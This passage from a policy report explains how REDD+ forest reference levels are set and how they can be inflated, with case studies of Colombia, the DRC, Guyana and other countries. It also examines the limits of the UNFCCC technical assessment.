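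The yearly rise in the level is harder to defend. Over the five years, Colombia's emissions were 43 million tonnes below its level. If the level had stayed at its 2018 value, emissions would have been 11 million tonnes above it. The whole net result therefore depends on assuming that clearing would have kept accelerating until 2022, and most of it comes from that year alone.

Colombia's third level uses a reference period of 2013 to 2022 and was 142.2 million tonnes as first submitted, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level*. Unlike the second level, it also covers forest degradation, so the two are not directly comparable. But the reference period now includes the years of heavy clearing after the peace agreement, which will raise the average whether or not Colombia adjusts its level again.

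### The Democratic Republic of the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo went much further above its history without, officially, adjusting anything. Its emissions averaged 483.7 million tonnes a year in 2000 to 2010 and 830.5 million in 2010 to 2014. The government drew a straight line through the midpoints of the two periods, 2005 and 2012, and extended it. The average for 2015 to 2019 is the line's value in 2017:

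level = later average + 5/7 × (later average − earlier average)

This gives 1,078 million tonnes a year, which is 85% above the average for 2000 to 2014. The difference of 495 million tonnes would be worth $2.5 billion a year at $5 a tonne. The UNFCCC's *Report of the technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level* (2018) lists "No" for an adjustment for national circumstances, because the increase comes from a trend. A rule that restricted adjustments but not trends would not have applied to this increase.

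The formula also magnifies errors. Each tonne of error in the later average changes the level by 1.7 tonnes, so the reported margin of 67 million tonnes in that average becomes about 114 million in the level. An error in the earlier average moves the level in the opposite direction. During the assessment, the government added sample plots in provinces it had covered thinly, which raised the earlier average from 351 to 484 million tonnes and barely changed the later one. This higher estimate of past clearing lowered the level by 103 million tonnes a year.

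The assessors pointed out that two data points cannot establish a robust trend. They also suspected that the unequal lengths of the periods exaggerated the increase. If farmers clear a plot and let it regrow within ten years, satellite pictures from 2000 and 2010 both show forest, and the clearing is not counted. Fewer such clearings would be missed over four years. The government answered that growing numbers of farmers had shortened fallow periods to about three to five years, too short for forest to return. It rejected an average as too low, and the 2010 to 2014 figure because using it would assume that emissions had stopped growing.

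### Gold prices in the Guiana Shield

Dezécache and colleagues tested how much a forecaster's choice of method can change a deforestation forecast. They used satellite data on clearing from 2001 to 2014 in Guyana, Suriname, French Guiana and the Brazilian state of Amapá to project deforestation up to 2050 under nine scenarios. Seven were formulas, most of them previously proposed for setting payments. The other two were models that predicted clearing from population growth and the price of gold.

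The highest scenario exceeded the lowest by two orders of magnitude. It came from the consulting firm McKinsey, which assumed that people in Guyana would clear all the forest outside protected and indigenous areas. Without that scenario, the gap was still more than one order of magnitude. Dezécache and colleagues then calculated what each country would earn if it kept clearing forest at its historical rate. Under the higher scenarios, countries would receive large sums without reducing their rate of deforestation.

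The gold models gave some of the lowest forecasts, but these also varied a good deal with the assumed gold price. In the low-price version gold stayed at its average for 2001 to 2014, and in the high-price version it cost $3,077 an ounce, twice the highest price of those years. Predicted clearing in Guyana and Suriname was 2.9 times as high in the high-price version, so a ministry in either country could have nearly tripled its forecast by assuming the higher price. The price made almost no difference in French Guiana and Amapá, where the authorities had cracked down on illegal mining. Most reviewers in 2018 would probably have rejected $3,077 as far-fetched, yet gold passed it in 2025. A fall in the gold price could also mislead, because it would reduce clearing and make the government's forest policy look successful.

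Dezécache and colleagues see a risk of baseline inflation because these countries can earn much only by showing that clearing will rise, and there is no agreed way to choose among the scenarios. They doubt the highest scenarios because the region has poor soils and few people, most of whom live in towns, except in Guyana. In 2004 Suriname agreed with a Chinese company on 40,000 hectares of oil palm, but the project was delayed by more than ten years. At the region's average carbon density, an adjustment for that plantation would have added 19 million tonnes to the reference level, worth $97 million at $5 a tonne, even though the trees were still standing a decade later. However, the gold models cannot rule out a plantation boom, because they assume no great shift in development, which is the kind of change an adjustment is meant to cover.

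### The limits in payment standards

Buyers can be stricter than the UN. The Green Climate Fund's scorecard led Papua New Guinea to replace its trend with an average. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's Carbon Fund allows adjustments under two conditions, which the UNFCCC describes in its assessment of Congo's second level. First, long-term deforestation must have been minimal across the country, and forest cover must still be high. Second, national circumstances must make future clearing likely to exceed the historical rate. Satellite data can show whether a country meets the first condition, but judging the second requires another forecast. The assessors concluded that Congo's adjustment for its economic zones would meet the conditions if the country completed the zones.

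The fund also caps the addition at 0.1% of the forest's carbon stock a year, which is roughly the carbon released by clearing one hectare in every thousand. A country that clears 0.05% of its forest a year could triple the deforestation in its level and stay within the cap.

FAO reports that the Republic of the Congo used the cap in a proposal for two northern provinces, Sangha and Likouala. Historical emissions there were 6.2 million tonnes a year, and the government added 5.1 million, the maximum allowed. It estimated that planned farms would emit 5.5 million tonnes a year, just above the cap. At $5 a tonne, the cap limits the amount the fund could overpay because of this adjustment to $26 million a year. But the cap depends on how much carbon a forest holds, not on how threatened it is, so a province with no road planned has the same maximum as one that holds as much carbon and is about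 to be cleared.

The fund's first condition also seems to select the wrong countries. The Republic of the Congo meets it, although its emissions stayed near their old average while the government forecast that they would almost double. Colombia would probably fail it, although clearing there was already heavy and the adjusted level came much closer to later emissions than the historical average did. A rule requiring evidence that the extra clearing had begun would have sorted these countries better, though two cases are not many to judge by. Such a rule would also give a government that wanted a higher level a reason to let that clearing begin.

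## How can a government or landholder push the level up?

A government can raise its reference level by letting clearing begin, but this is the most destructive way and seldom the easiest. An official can instead base the level on the past years with the most clearing, or choose a definition of forest under which a decline shows up. A government can also wait to join a scheme until just after clearing has peaked. Landholders have none of these options, but they cut down the trees, so they can raise the level without knowing it exists.

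### Choosing the years

In a hypothetical country, people normally clear 60,000 hectares of forest a year. Fires during a drought raise the loss to 100,000 hectares a year for two years. When the rain returns, the loss falls back to 60,000 hectares a year for reasons unrelated to policy. Each hectare lost releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at $5 a tonne, each hectare of credited reduction is worth $2,000.

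If the government bases its reference level on five ordinary years, the level is 60,000 hectares and the country correctly earns nothing. If the five years include the drought, the level is 76,000 hectares and the country earns $32 million a year only because the drought ended. If the government uses ten years that include the drought, the level is 68,000 hectares and the country earns $16 million a year.

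Where the rules leave the period open, as they do for reports to the UN convention, a government can easily raise the level by choosing years with heavy clearing. It can usually find a respectable reason for the choice, such as the year in which good satellite images begin. For example, the Rights and Resources Initiative, a coalition that works for the land rights of forest peoples, compares clearing in the Brazilian Amazon with the average for 1996 to 2005. That decade includes the heavy clearing before the sharp fall that began after 2004, so later years look good beside it. But an honest analyst might well have chosen the same decade, since it was the last one before the fall, so the level alone doesn't show whether someone meant to inflate it. The same is true of the baselines of individual forest projects. According to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation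 work* (2023), these may fail because conditions changed or because someone inflated them opportunistically.

### Choosing what counts as forest and as carbon

If a country uses the same estimate of emissions per hectare to calculate its reference level and its later emissions, an estimate that is 30% too high gives it 30% too many credits. But a high estimate can't make an increase in clearing look like a reduction, as changing the reference years can.

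Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023) found that the rules for single-site projects let developers choose the equations that yield the most credits, and that developers' estimates of forest carbon were 23% to 30% above the mean of researchers' estimates. The researchers may be wrong about a particular forest, but if the developers' errors were innocent, we would expect their estimates to be too low about as often as too high.

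A government can also raise the level by adding carbon pools, the places where a forest stores carbon, such as trunks, roots, dead wood and soil. These pools hold real carbon, and the Amazon Fund corrected an omission when it began to count roots. But a country whose clearing has fallen earns more with every pool it adds, so it has a reason to look for missing pools and no such reason to look for errors that overstate its carbon.

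The definition of forest can have a larger effect, because it determines which clearing is counted. Countries define forest by minimum tree cover, height and area. Suppose a country loses a steady 50,000 hectares of dense forest a year, while clearing in a nearby dry woodland has fallen from 40,000 to 20,000 hectares a year because farmers have used up the good soil. If the minimum is 30% tree cover, the woodland doesn't count as forest and the country has no reduction to report, but if the minimum is 10%, it can report a reduction of 20,000 hectares a year.

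The evidence that sellers use this freedom comes from projects, not national governments. Judging by Teo and colleagues' ranking of causes, the choice of carbon estimates matters less than the choice of years or method. Similarly, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* attributes over-crediting in projects to developers' control areas and models, not to their choice of forest-cover data.

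### Joining just after a peak

TREES fixes the reference period as the five years before a country joins, so the country can't pick a decade when clearing was high, but it can still decide when to join. If the country with the drought joins just before the fires, its level is 60,000 hectares, it clears an average of 76,000 over the next five years, and it earns nothing. If it waits until the fires are over, its level is 76,000 hectares and it earns $160 million over five years. Waiting costs it only what it might have earned in the meantime.

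Ordinary variation in clearing is enough for this to work, even without a drought. Suppose clearing has no trend and varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of 25% of its long-run average. The five-year average then has a standard deviation of about 11%. A government that joined on a random date would be as likely to get a low level as a high one, but if it joined only when the five-year average was above normal, its level would be about 9% too high on average. Reported reductions typically range from 10% to 40%, so an error of 9% could account for nearly all of a small reduction and about a quarter of a large one.

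This is adverse selection, the tendency of those with generous baselines to join a voluntary scheme while others stay out. The economists van Benthem and Kerr trace it to errors in the baselines that a scheme assigns (*Optimizing Voluntary Deforestation Policy in the Face of Adverse Selection*, 2010). In *Bigger is Better* (2011), they argue for schemes on a larger scale. In a large area, an overestimate in one valley can offset an underestimate in the next. But size helps less with the timing of enrolment, because a drought or a beef boom can affect a whole country at once.

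Adverse selection can happen without anyone scheming. A state where clearing is rising will find that it would earn no credits, and its governor will lose interest, while investors will seek out states where clearing has just dropped.

The Brazilian Amazon was in the second position in 2023. According to Mongabay's *Jurisdictional REDD+ ready to fund forest-positive, socially inclusive development in the Amazon* (2023), a commentary by supporters of such programmes, a steep decline in deforestation had left several states ready to issue many credits from 2024. The supporters regard this as a strength because the buyer rewards reductions that have already happened. But if clearing fell before a state had any credits to sell, something other than the sales may have caused the fall, and the new federal government that took office in January 2023 is an obvious candidate. The best reply is that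 clearing could rise again without the money, as it did in Brazil in the years after 2012. The credits would then be additional because they prevented a rebound, not because they caused the fall.

Jurisdictional programmes in the Brazilian Amazon could bring in up to $20 billion, according to an estimate by the Earth Innovation Institute, a research group, reported in Mongabay's *Report sees $20b in revenue for Amazon REDD+ projects despite unmet promises* (2025). If clearing averaged half the correct reference level over the life of the programmes, setting the level 10% too high would add a fifth to the credits, worth up to $4 billion.

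Under ART's rules, a country's crediting level cannot increase when it is renewed (ART, 2025), so a government that lets clearing surge in the first crediting period won't get a higher level for the second. It may still hold back on reducing clearing so that its level doesn't drop, a danger that Banerjee, Franks and colleagues (2026) call a ratchet effect in *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration*. The rule also makes the first level more valuable, because the country can never get a higher one, so the best time to inflate a level is before joining.

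### The reward for clearing early

Suppose people clear *x* extra hectares during a reference period of *n* years. The average for the period rises by *x*/*n* hectares a year. The country compares its clearing with that average in each of the *m* years of the crediting period, so it gains credits for

*x* × *m* / *n* hectares

If the reference and crediting periods are both five years long, clearing an extra 10,000 hectares during the reference period brings credits for 10,000 hectares that nobody saved. If the reference period is ten years and the crediting period is five, it brings credits for 5,000. In both cases, somebody also keeps the cleared land as pasture.

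The formula assumes that the extra clearing doesn't affect what happens later, and that the country stays below its reference level, since otherwise it earns nothing. Often, though, people who clear early are only doing sooner what they would have done anyway. Then clearing in the crediting period also drops by *x* hectares, and the country gains credits for

*x* × (1 + *m* / *n*) hectares

The table shows the credits from 10,000 hectares of early clearing, in hectares, for a crediting period of five years.

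| How the country sets its level | If the land would otherwise have stayed forest | If people would have cleared it in the crediting period |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year average | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Ten-year average | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Ten-year straight line, with the early clearing in the last year | about 25,000 | about 35,000 |

In the right-hand column, the country loses as much forest as it would have lost without the scheme, but a few years earlier. The donor still pays for 20,000 hectares under the five-year average. The straight line is again the most sensitive to one unusual year.

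At $2,000 a hectare, the credits in the top left cell are worth $20 million. Environmental Defense Fund's *Average Prices for Jurisdictional REDD+ Credits to Reach $15 in 2028* (2024) forecasts a price three times as high, which would make them worth $60 million.

A government rarely clears much forest itself, but it can let others do so. It can cancel patrols, speed up permits, or put off a planned crackdown until the crediting period starts. All of these are cheap, and cancelling patrols saves money. But the country loses forest, and the government gets bad publicity and may lose a donor.

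An individual landholder has almost no reason to clear land in order to raise the level. Imagine a state that uses a five-year average and divides its payments equally among 10,000 ranchers. If one of them clears an extra 100 hectares, the state gains $200,000, but the rancher's share is only $20, far less than the cost of clearing the land. If ranchers clear more land before a scheme starts, they are almost certainly doing it for some other reason.

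### What has happened so far

Garcia and Sanford (2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used satellite data to look for gaming in every jurisdiction eligible for the voluntary carbon market's jurisdictional programmes. By then, buyers had committed more than $3 billion to TREES credits.

Errors in existing baselines are partly predictable. In one study, two simple metrics predicted over 30% of the errors, and jurisdictions that used them to decide whether to enrol could generate millions of credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. The rules also discourage jurisdictions from joining if clearing there is rising. If the 30% is a share of the variation in the errors, and the errors follow a bell curve around zero, a government that joined only when the metrics predicted too high a reference level would get, on average, 55% of the excess it could get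 with perfect foresight. That is a large share for a calculation a junior analyst could do.

Yet Garcia and Sanford found no systematic evidence that jurisdictions had exploited this so far. They did find that about half of the enrolled jurisdictions had significant temporary increases in clearing just before crediting began. If clearing in the last of five reference years is 30% above normal, the average rises by 6%. When clearing returns to normal, the jurisdiction gets credit each year for a reduction of about 6% until the crediting period ends.

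Garcia and Sanford think the increases occurred because private landowners expected restrictions once their jurisdiction had enrolled, and cleared land while they still could. The timing fits, but it would also fit if governments joined just after a peak. A government might enrol because a surge in clearing had alarmed it, without considering its baseline. Similarly, people tend to enrol in job training after a bad year, and their earnings then partly recover on their own, which makes the training look more effective than it was. The lack of evidence for strategic enrolment counts against the idea that governments timed their entry deliberately, but it doesn't make it less likely that they joined out of alarm. Under either explanation, the reference level is too high because the reference period includes the surge.

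### Clearing to beat a coming rule

Landowners have often cleared forest because they expected a new rule. Llopis, Haddaway and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction*, collected examples from several continents:

- In the United States, landowners destroyed the habitat of endangered species on their property after the government had listed the species but before the protection took effect.
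- In Queensland, Australia, landholders rushed to clear native woodland ahead of restrictions from the 1990s to the 2010s, a practice known as "panic clearing".
- In north-eastern Madagascar, people living at the forest edge cleared more in order to secure farmland before a protected area was in place.
- In Sumatra and Kalimantan, in Indonesia, clearing came ahead of a voluntary certificate for sustainable palm oil.
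- In Cambodia, people cleared forest before a land registration programme, in the hope of getting title to the plots.

Of the eleven places in their table of examples, only Benin, which also had a land registration programme, showed no such behaviour. The table is not a reliable guide to how often people clear early, because Llopis and colleagues drew the examples from studies they had gathered over the years and suggestions from experts who answered an appeal on Twitter. Studies that find a rush to clear are more memorable than those that find nothing. The table is part of the plan for a systematic map, a survey of all the evidence on the subject, whose results have not yet been published.

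The examples also don't involve anyone trying to raise a baseline. Only one, from the state of Rio de Janeiro, concerns a scheme that pays people to look after nature, and there people acted in anticipation by stopping forest from growing back. In the others, people were trying to escape a restriction or establish a claim to land. A REDD+ programme could easily create these motives if ranchers expect it to bring stricter enforcement.

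East Kalimantan, Indonesia, one of the first provinces to receive payments for results, shows no clear sign of a rush. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (2026) compares it with a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble it, and finds no statistically significant effect on clearing or degradation over a two-year anticipation period and the crediting period from 2019 to 2024. With only one province to examine, the study could have missed a modest rush.

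The two motives need different remedies. The early cut-off date that Santilli and colleagues proposed would deal with governments that let people clear forest to raise the level. Ranchers who want to get ahead of a restriction will clear anyway, and the date only keeps their clearing out of the reference level. If they clear land that they would otherwise have cleared in the crediting period, the country will still receive credit for the lull that follows, which is the 1 in the formula *x* × (1 + *m*/*n*). To prevent that, a government has to stop the rush, for example by enforcing the new restrictions from the day it announces them.

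Both motives can affect the level under TREES, because its reference period runs until crediting starts. If a state announces its plans two years before crediting starts, two of the five reference years come after the announcement. An earlier reference period would avoid this, but the level would be more out of date wherever clearing is rising or falling.

### Why governments have been poor at this

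Elections probably do much to deter governments from raising the level this way. Suppose a governor with a four-year term relaxes enforcement in 2027 to raise the level for 2028 to 2032. The fires and bad press come that year, but the money comes only after auditors have checked each year's results and a buyer has paid, and by then somebody else may be governor. Even a patient finance ministry would discount the gain. At an interest rate of 10%, $2,000 a hectare paid in equal parts over the next five years is worth about $1,500 at the start.

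Slow procedure makes it difficult to time enrolment. A government has to map its forest, consult the people who live there, agree how to share the money, and find an auditor and a buyer. By the time it finishes, the deforestation peak it meant to exploit may have left the five-year window. Many governments struggle with this work even when they do it honestly. The Environmental Defense Fund notes that forest countries may lack the technical capacity to produce high-quality credits, and a ministry that can't yet calculate its reference level is unlikely to be able to manipulate it well.

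Governments have also had little reason to enrol strategically, because there have been few sales. By June 2024, only Guyana, Costa Rica and Ghana had signed deals in the voluntary market, and only Guyana had issued credits, for which it had received $150 million. With so few cases, a study could easily miss strategic enrolment even if some governments had tried it.

These obstacles are likely to shrink. A price of $15 would triple the reward for every hectare by which a government inflates its reference level. Donors and investors are paying for the missing technical skills, and a consultant who can calculate a reference level can also calculate what it would be if the country joined two years later. *Natural Climate Solution Carbon Credits*, a guide from the business association WBCSD, describes how companies can finance programmes up front or agree to buy credits before a country has issued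 them. This helps governments that can't afford rangers, but it also means the money arrives while the governor who decides when to join is still in office. A company that has financed a programme in return for a share of its credits will want a high reference level too, and it may well employ better analysts than the forest ministry.

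## What does the UN technical assessment check, and what does it leave alone?

Two outside experts assess every reference level that a country submits to the UNFCCC and publish their findings. They catch many mistakes, but their job does not include judging whether the country would have emitted that much without payment, and they cannot reject a level.

### What the decisions require

The convention's member countries set the rules in three decisions, which the UNFCCC's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016) reprints. Decision 4/CP.15, from 2009, has only one sentence on reference levels: countries should set them transparently, "taking into account historic data, and adjust for national circumstances".

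Decision 12/CP.17, from 2011, lists what a submission should contain:

- the historical data behind the level
- the data sets, methods, models and assumptions, with a description of relevant policies and plans
- the carbon pools, gases and activities that the country counted, with its reasons for omitting any others (it should not omit significant ones)
- the definition of forest, with an explanation if the country uses a different one elsewhere

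The level must also be consistent with the country's greenhouse gas inventory, the national account of emissions that it reports to the convention. Under the decision's step-wise approach, a country with poor data can start with a rough level, or a level for one region, and improve it in later submissions. The decision does not set the method, or the length and years of the reference period.

The information a country supplies should be transparent, complete, consistent and accurate. "Complete" here means that someone else could use it to reconstruct the reference level. A bad forecast can easily meet that standard. If a ministry assumed that gold would cost $10,000 an ounce and published its spreadsheet, anyone could reconstruct the result.

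Decision 13/CP.19, from 2013, sets the assessment's procedure and its two objectives. The assessors judge how far the submission follows the 2011 guidelines, and they offer the country a "facilitative, non-intrusive, technical exchange of information" to help it build better levels. An annex lists nine things to check, most of which concern the quality of the information, such as whether the level matches the inventory and whether the country has justified what it left out. The assessors also check whether the country has described its policy plans and whether it has built assumptions about future policy changes into the level. They must "refrain from making any judgment on domestic policies" that the country took into account.

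This restriction covers only domestic policies, so assessors can still question a forecast of the gold price or a guess about how fast companies will clear the land they hold. The assessors of the Republic of the Congo's first level questioned a guess of that kind at some length. The annex allows this because assessors are supposed to check how accurate the submitted information is, including the assumptions. But they are not required to estimate the counterfactual themselves, and the country still decides the number. It "may modify" its level in response to their comments.

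### From submission to published report

The assessors meet once a year in Bonn, and a country must submit its level at least ten weeks beforehand. The convention's secretariat picks two land-use experts from a UN roster, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Neither may be a national of the country under assessment or be funded by it for the work.

The experts get the papers eight weeks before the session and can ask questions until a week after it. The country then has eight weeks to answer, and it can send a modified level with its answers. The experts have 16 weeks from the session to draft their report if the country has changed its level, and 12 if it has not. The country has 12 weeks to comment on the draft, and the experts then have four weeks to finish it. The process should take at most 42 weeks from the submission deadline. In practice, Guyana waited eleven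 months from submission to publication, and Cuba, whose level other experts assessed at the same session, waited more than fourteen.

When the country later reports reductions and wants payment for them, experts carry out a second review. Under a companion decision, 14/CP.19, they check that the country measured its results in the same way as its assessed level. The decision does not require them to reassess the level, so an inflated forecast that passes the first review will normally pass the second.

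### Guyana's level

In December 2024 Guyana submitted a forest reference level of 141.86 million tonnes a year, with a reference period of 2018 to 2022. After questions from the two assessors, Guyana replaced it with two levels: 32.70 million tonnes for emissions and −68.11 million for the carbon its standing forests absorb, according to the UNFCCC's *Technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level of Guyana* (2025).

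Most of the difference came from a sign error. Guyana had entered the carbon its forests absorb as a positive number and added it to the emissions. Without those 106.5 million tonnes, the original level would have been about 35.4 million, so the emissions part fell by only 2.7 million, or 8%. But without the correction, a donor comparing the first figure with Guyana's actual emissions of about 11 million tonnes a year would have calculated a reduction of 131 million tonnes that never happened, worth $654 million a year at $5 a tonne.

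The assessors also prompted several smaller corrections:

- Guyana had assumed that soil releases all its carbon in the year of clearing, at 67.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, spread the loss over twenty years. That reduced the figure to 4.2 tonnes per hectare per year.
- In much of the forest, Guyana had counted the growth of living trees without subtracting the trees that die. Switching to net growth cut the yearly removals from 106.5 to 68.1 million tonnes.
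- Guyana had assumed that cleared land holds no carbon at all. It now allows for the carbon in crops and in plots under shifting cultivation.
- It had treated the soil of mines like the soil of farms, which probably understated the emissions. This correction raised the estimate.

The change in the soil figure comes to only about half a million tonnes across the 8,002 hectares that Guyana counts as cleared each year. It mainly affects when the loss is counted, because the soil keeps losing carbon for years after clearing.

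Some errors remained. Guyana had lowered its estimate of clearing from 9,535 hectares a year to 8,002 because some of the newly cleared land lay in strips around mines that it had already counted as degraded. Degraded forest still holds carbon and releases it when miners clear it, so the assessors wanted Guyana to count this land at a lower rate per hectare instead of leaving it out. They also thought Guyana had probably overstated its emissions from degradation by ignoring regrowth after logging. They listed both points for future improvement, and the reference level stayed as it was.

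These corrections to the emissions are all small next to the adjustment for national circumstances. Guyana's measured emissions averaged 11.04 million tonnes a year, 7.53 million from deforestation and 3.51 million from degradation. Guyana then added 0.1% of the carbon stored in its forests, or 21.65 million tonnes, which raised the level by 196% and made two-thirds of it a forecast. If emissions stayed at their 2018–2022 average, a donor that paid against this level would owe Guyana $108 million a year at $5 a tonne.

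Guyana's reasons were new infrastructure, a growing population, economic development, and rising gold and timber prices. When the assessors asked for evidence, Guyana said that only some of its analyses had used historical data to measure how these pressures affect clearing. It pointed to 2012, when the gold price was at its highest for 2009 to 2015 and the deforestation rate, at 0.079%, was among the highest. It had chosen 0.1% on this basis "to be conservative". Guyana added a detailed justification to its modified submission. The assessors commended it for the additional information but gave no opinion on whether the forecast was plausible.

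A rough check against Guyana's own figures suggests that its reference level was high. If 0.1% of the carbon stock is 21.65 million tonnes, then clearing at the 2012 rate of 0.079% every year would release about 17 million tonnes a year. Adding current degradation brings the total to about 21 million. The reference level is 12 million tonnes higher because Guyana added the 0.1% to its past emissions instead of replacing them with it. "Conservative" is also an odd word for raising the rate from 0.079% to 0.1%. In carbon accounting, it usually means picking the number that earns fewer credits. The Carbon Fund also caps adjustments at 0.1% of the carbon stock, which may explain the figure better than the price of gold does.

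The forecast could still turn out to be about right, because gold has become far more expensive since 2012 and the model by Dezécache and colleagues predicts much more clearing in Guyana when gold prices are high. The assessors could have asked Guyana for a calculation using such a model, but their instructions didn't require it, and Guyana could have declined to change its reference level whatever the result.

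### Levels before and after assessment

Four other countries had their levels assessed in the same week as Guyana, in March 2025, and Nigeria submitted one in 2026. The table compares each country's first proposed level with its final one. A negative level means that forests absorb more carbon than they release.

| Country | First submitted (million tonnes a year) | After assessment (million tonnes a year) | Change |
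|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | 141.86 | 32.70 emissions, −68.11 removals | Mostly a corrected sign |
| Burkina Faso | 13.79 | 10.74 | −22% |
| Sudan (deforestation) | 6.93 | 9.32 | +34% |
| Cuba | 19.23 | 20.41 | +6%, with a different area, period and activities |
| Nigeria | 58.40 | 58.61 | +0.4% |
| Senegal | −8.86 | −8.86 | None |

Six countries are too few to show whether assessment lowers levels on average, but they do show that it can raise them. Sudan's deforestation level rose by a third, mostly because the country corrected errors in its parameters, according to the UNFCCC's *Proposed forest reference emission levels and forest reference level of the Sudan* (2026). Sudan also added a level of 1.68 million tonnes for forest degradation, which its first version had left out. The UNFCCC's *Technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level of Burkina Faso* (2026) explains that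 Burkina Faso's level changed mainly because of a new estimate of emissions from fires and the inclusion of dead leaves and twigs on the forest floor. At $5 a tonne, the changes raised the value of Sudan's deforestation level by $12 million a year and lowered the value of Burkina Faso's level by $15 million a year. The UNFCCC's *Technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level of Nigeria* records hardly any change.

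A reference level can go through assessment unchanged even when the assessors find problems with it. In the UNFCCC's *Technical assessment of the proposed forest reference level of Senegal* (2026), they found the submission only "partially in accordance" with the guidelines. Senegal's inventory showed its forests absorbing slightly more carbon from 2010 to 2018, while the calculations for its reference level showed the amount falling by more than half, from 13.8 to 6.1 million tonnes a year. The assessors found a likely reason for the difference in the spreadsheet, where Senegal had counted regrowth in burnt forest for only one year after each fire. Field measurements from 2007 and 2023 differed from both and suggested a general decline in the carbon that the forests hold, although some of the values were implausibly high. The assessors listed these problems for future improvement, and Senegal's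 assessed level remained at the proposed −8.86 million tonnes.

Cuba first proposed a reference period of 2014 to 2019. In July 2025 it switched to 2014 to 2018, partly to match the length of the crediting period, 2019 to 2023. The change also removed an overlap between the two periods, so there was a good technical reason for it. But the crediting period had already ended, and a country in that position can work out its results under several reference periods before choosing which one to submit. The decisions do not forbid this. According to the UNFCCC's *Technical assessment of the proposed forest reference emission level of Cuba* (2026), the assessors' only request about the reference period was for a better description of the data. Burkina Faso had a similar freedom. Its 2020 level used data up to 2017, but its 2025 level stops at 2013.

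Cuba's level may have the same confusion of signs as Guyana's first version. The assessors warned that Cuba might have overestimated how much carbon its forests absorb, and therefore its level. Overestimating absorption would raise the level only if the positive figure of 20.41 million tonnes represents carbon absorbed, not emitted. If it does, the assessors let Cuba keep a positive sign while their colleagues in Bonn had Guyana make its own negative. A buyer who mistook Cuba's figure for emissions, and then saw its forests absorb 20 million tonnes, would count a reduction of about 40 million tonnes that never took place.

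### The case for a gentle review

Countries submit reference levels voluntarily, so a review that could fail them might deter some from submitting and make the rest more secretive. In May 2016, several environmental organisations brought together people who had built the early levels and people who had assessed them. Participants said that countries which opened up their data and assumptions got better advice and ended up with better levels (Aguilar-Amuchastegui, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2016, *Lessons Learned and Recommendations from Early UNFCCC REDD+ Reference Levels Submissions*). The country experts asked the assessors to work with them rather than against them. The assessors found Senegal's regrowth error in a spreadsheet that Senegal had chosen to share, which supports the participants' point about openness.

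Sovereignty is another reason the assessment leaves development plans alone. If two foreign experts ruled that a planned railway or plantation would never be built, they would in effect be judging the government's competence or honesty. Governments wrote the assessment rules, and few would have agreed to be judged that way by people with no responsibility for their economies. An assessor who spends a week in Bonn is also not in a strong position to judge a country's development plan.

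The step-wise approach seems to help countries improve. Sudan's previous reference level covered only part of its territory, while the new one covers the whole country and also counts forest degradation. Cuba expanded its level from part of the island to all of it during the assessment. If countries had to meet the highest standard at their first attempt, some might never have started, leaving buyers with less information.

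The main argument for not checking the counterfactual is that the payer can adjust for it separately. UN-REDD (2021), a UN programme that helps countries prepare for these payments, treats the reference level and the payment threshold as separate numbers. The decisions allow this. Under them, publishing a country's results online creates no rights or obligations, and results sold in a carbon market may have to meet further verification rules. A donor could therefore accept Guyana's 32.70 million tonnes as its UN reference level but pay only for reductions below the measured average of 11.04 million (a later section considers how well such stricter rules work).

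### "Assessed" and "approved"

The technical assessment has no pass mark, but people may mistake an assessed level for an approved one. Under the decisions, the UNFCCC's public online list, the information hub, should give each country's "assessed" level in tonnes with a link to the report. A reader who does not follow the link will not learn that two-thirds of Guyana's level is a forecast, or that Senegal's submission only partly met the guidelines.

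The reports are so polite that they can mislead an outsider. The assessors commend Guyana for correcting the sign of its removals, for mapping changes in its forests every year, and for explaining an adjustment that nearly triples its past emissions. They use the same word whether a country has fixed an error or only explained a choice. A finance ministry that skims the conclusions will read that Guyana's information is "transparent, complete and in overall accordance with the guidelines", and could easily conclude that the experts agreed with the forecast.

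Aguilar-Amuchastegui and colleagues report that the workshop participants, who were close to the process, agreed that a level could meet every criterion without being legitimate. Participants also thought that the assessments could not be consistent across countries, because there were few experts and their backgrounds differed. Assessors of reference levels did not have to pass an exam at the time, as reviewers of national inventories did. The rules also do not require anyone to check whether countries' levels are comparable, and participants noted that countries had little reason to make them so as long as donors did not ask for it.

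The misreading matters less for Norway and the Green Climate Fund, which have their own staff and rules, than for a company that wants to buy a few million tonnes or a small donor with one official in charge of forests. The company and the small donor are more likely to rely on the UN's label. Countries also benefit from keeping the label ambiguous, because a minister negotiating a price can truthfully say that UN experts have assessed the level.

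The UNFCCC could easily fix part of the problem, without giving the assessors new powers, by publishing their figures on the information hub beside the reference level. In Guyana's case, the assessors had already calculated the measured average, the size of the adjustment and the percentage it added, but these numbers are in a long table of findings inside the report. A buyer who saw 11.04 million tonnes measured and 21.65 million forecast on the hub could decide whether to pay for the forecast.

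## How inflated are national and regional reference levels?

The UN's experts don't estimate what a country would have emitted without payment. Outside researchers have made such estimates for dozens of single-site projects but for few countries or provinces, and nobody knows reliably how inflated reference levels are overall. The best evidence comes from the Brazilian Amazon and one Indonesian province. In both places, it suggests that manipulated reference levels were less of a problem than declines in forest clearing that the payments didn't cause.

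A reference level can exceed the deforestation that would have happened without the payment because a government chose the years or the forecast that would bring in the most money. Only this is inflation in the strict sense, since an honest estimate can also turn out too high, for example because investors never built a planned railway, or because a national crackdown or cheap beef reduced clearing regardless of the payment. The donor overpays in all these cases, but a rule against picking favourable years would only prevent deliberate inflation.

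### Testing a level when the whole country is enrolled

Researchers can compare a single-site project with similar forest nearby that has no project. When a whole country or province has enrolled, no such forest is left inside it, so they have to look elsewhere for a comparison.

They can look to other jurisdictions. In a method called synthetic control, the researcher makes up a weighted mix of places without a programme. The weights are chosen so that clearing in the mix closely matches clearing in the enrolled province before the programme began. After that,

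effect in year *t* = clearing in the province − Σ *w*ⱼ × clearing in place *j*

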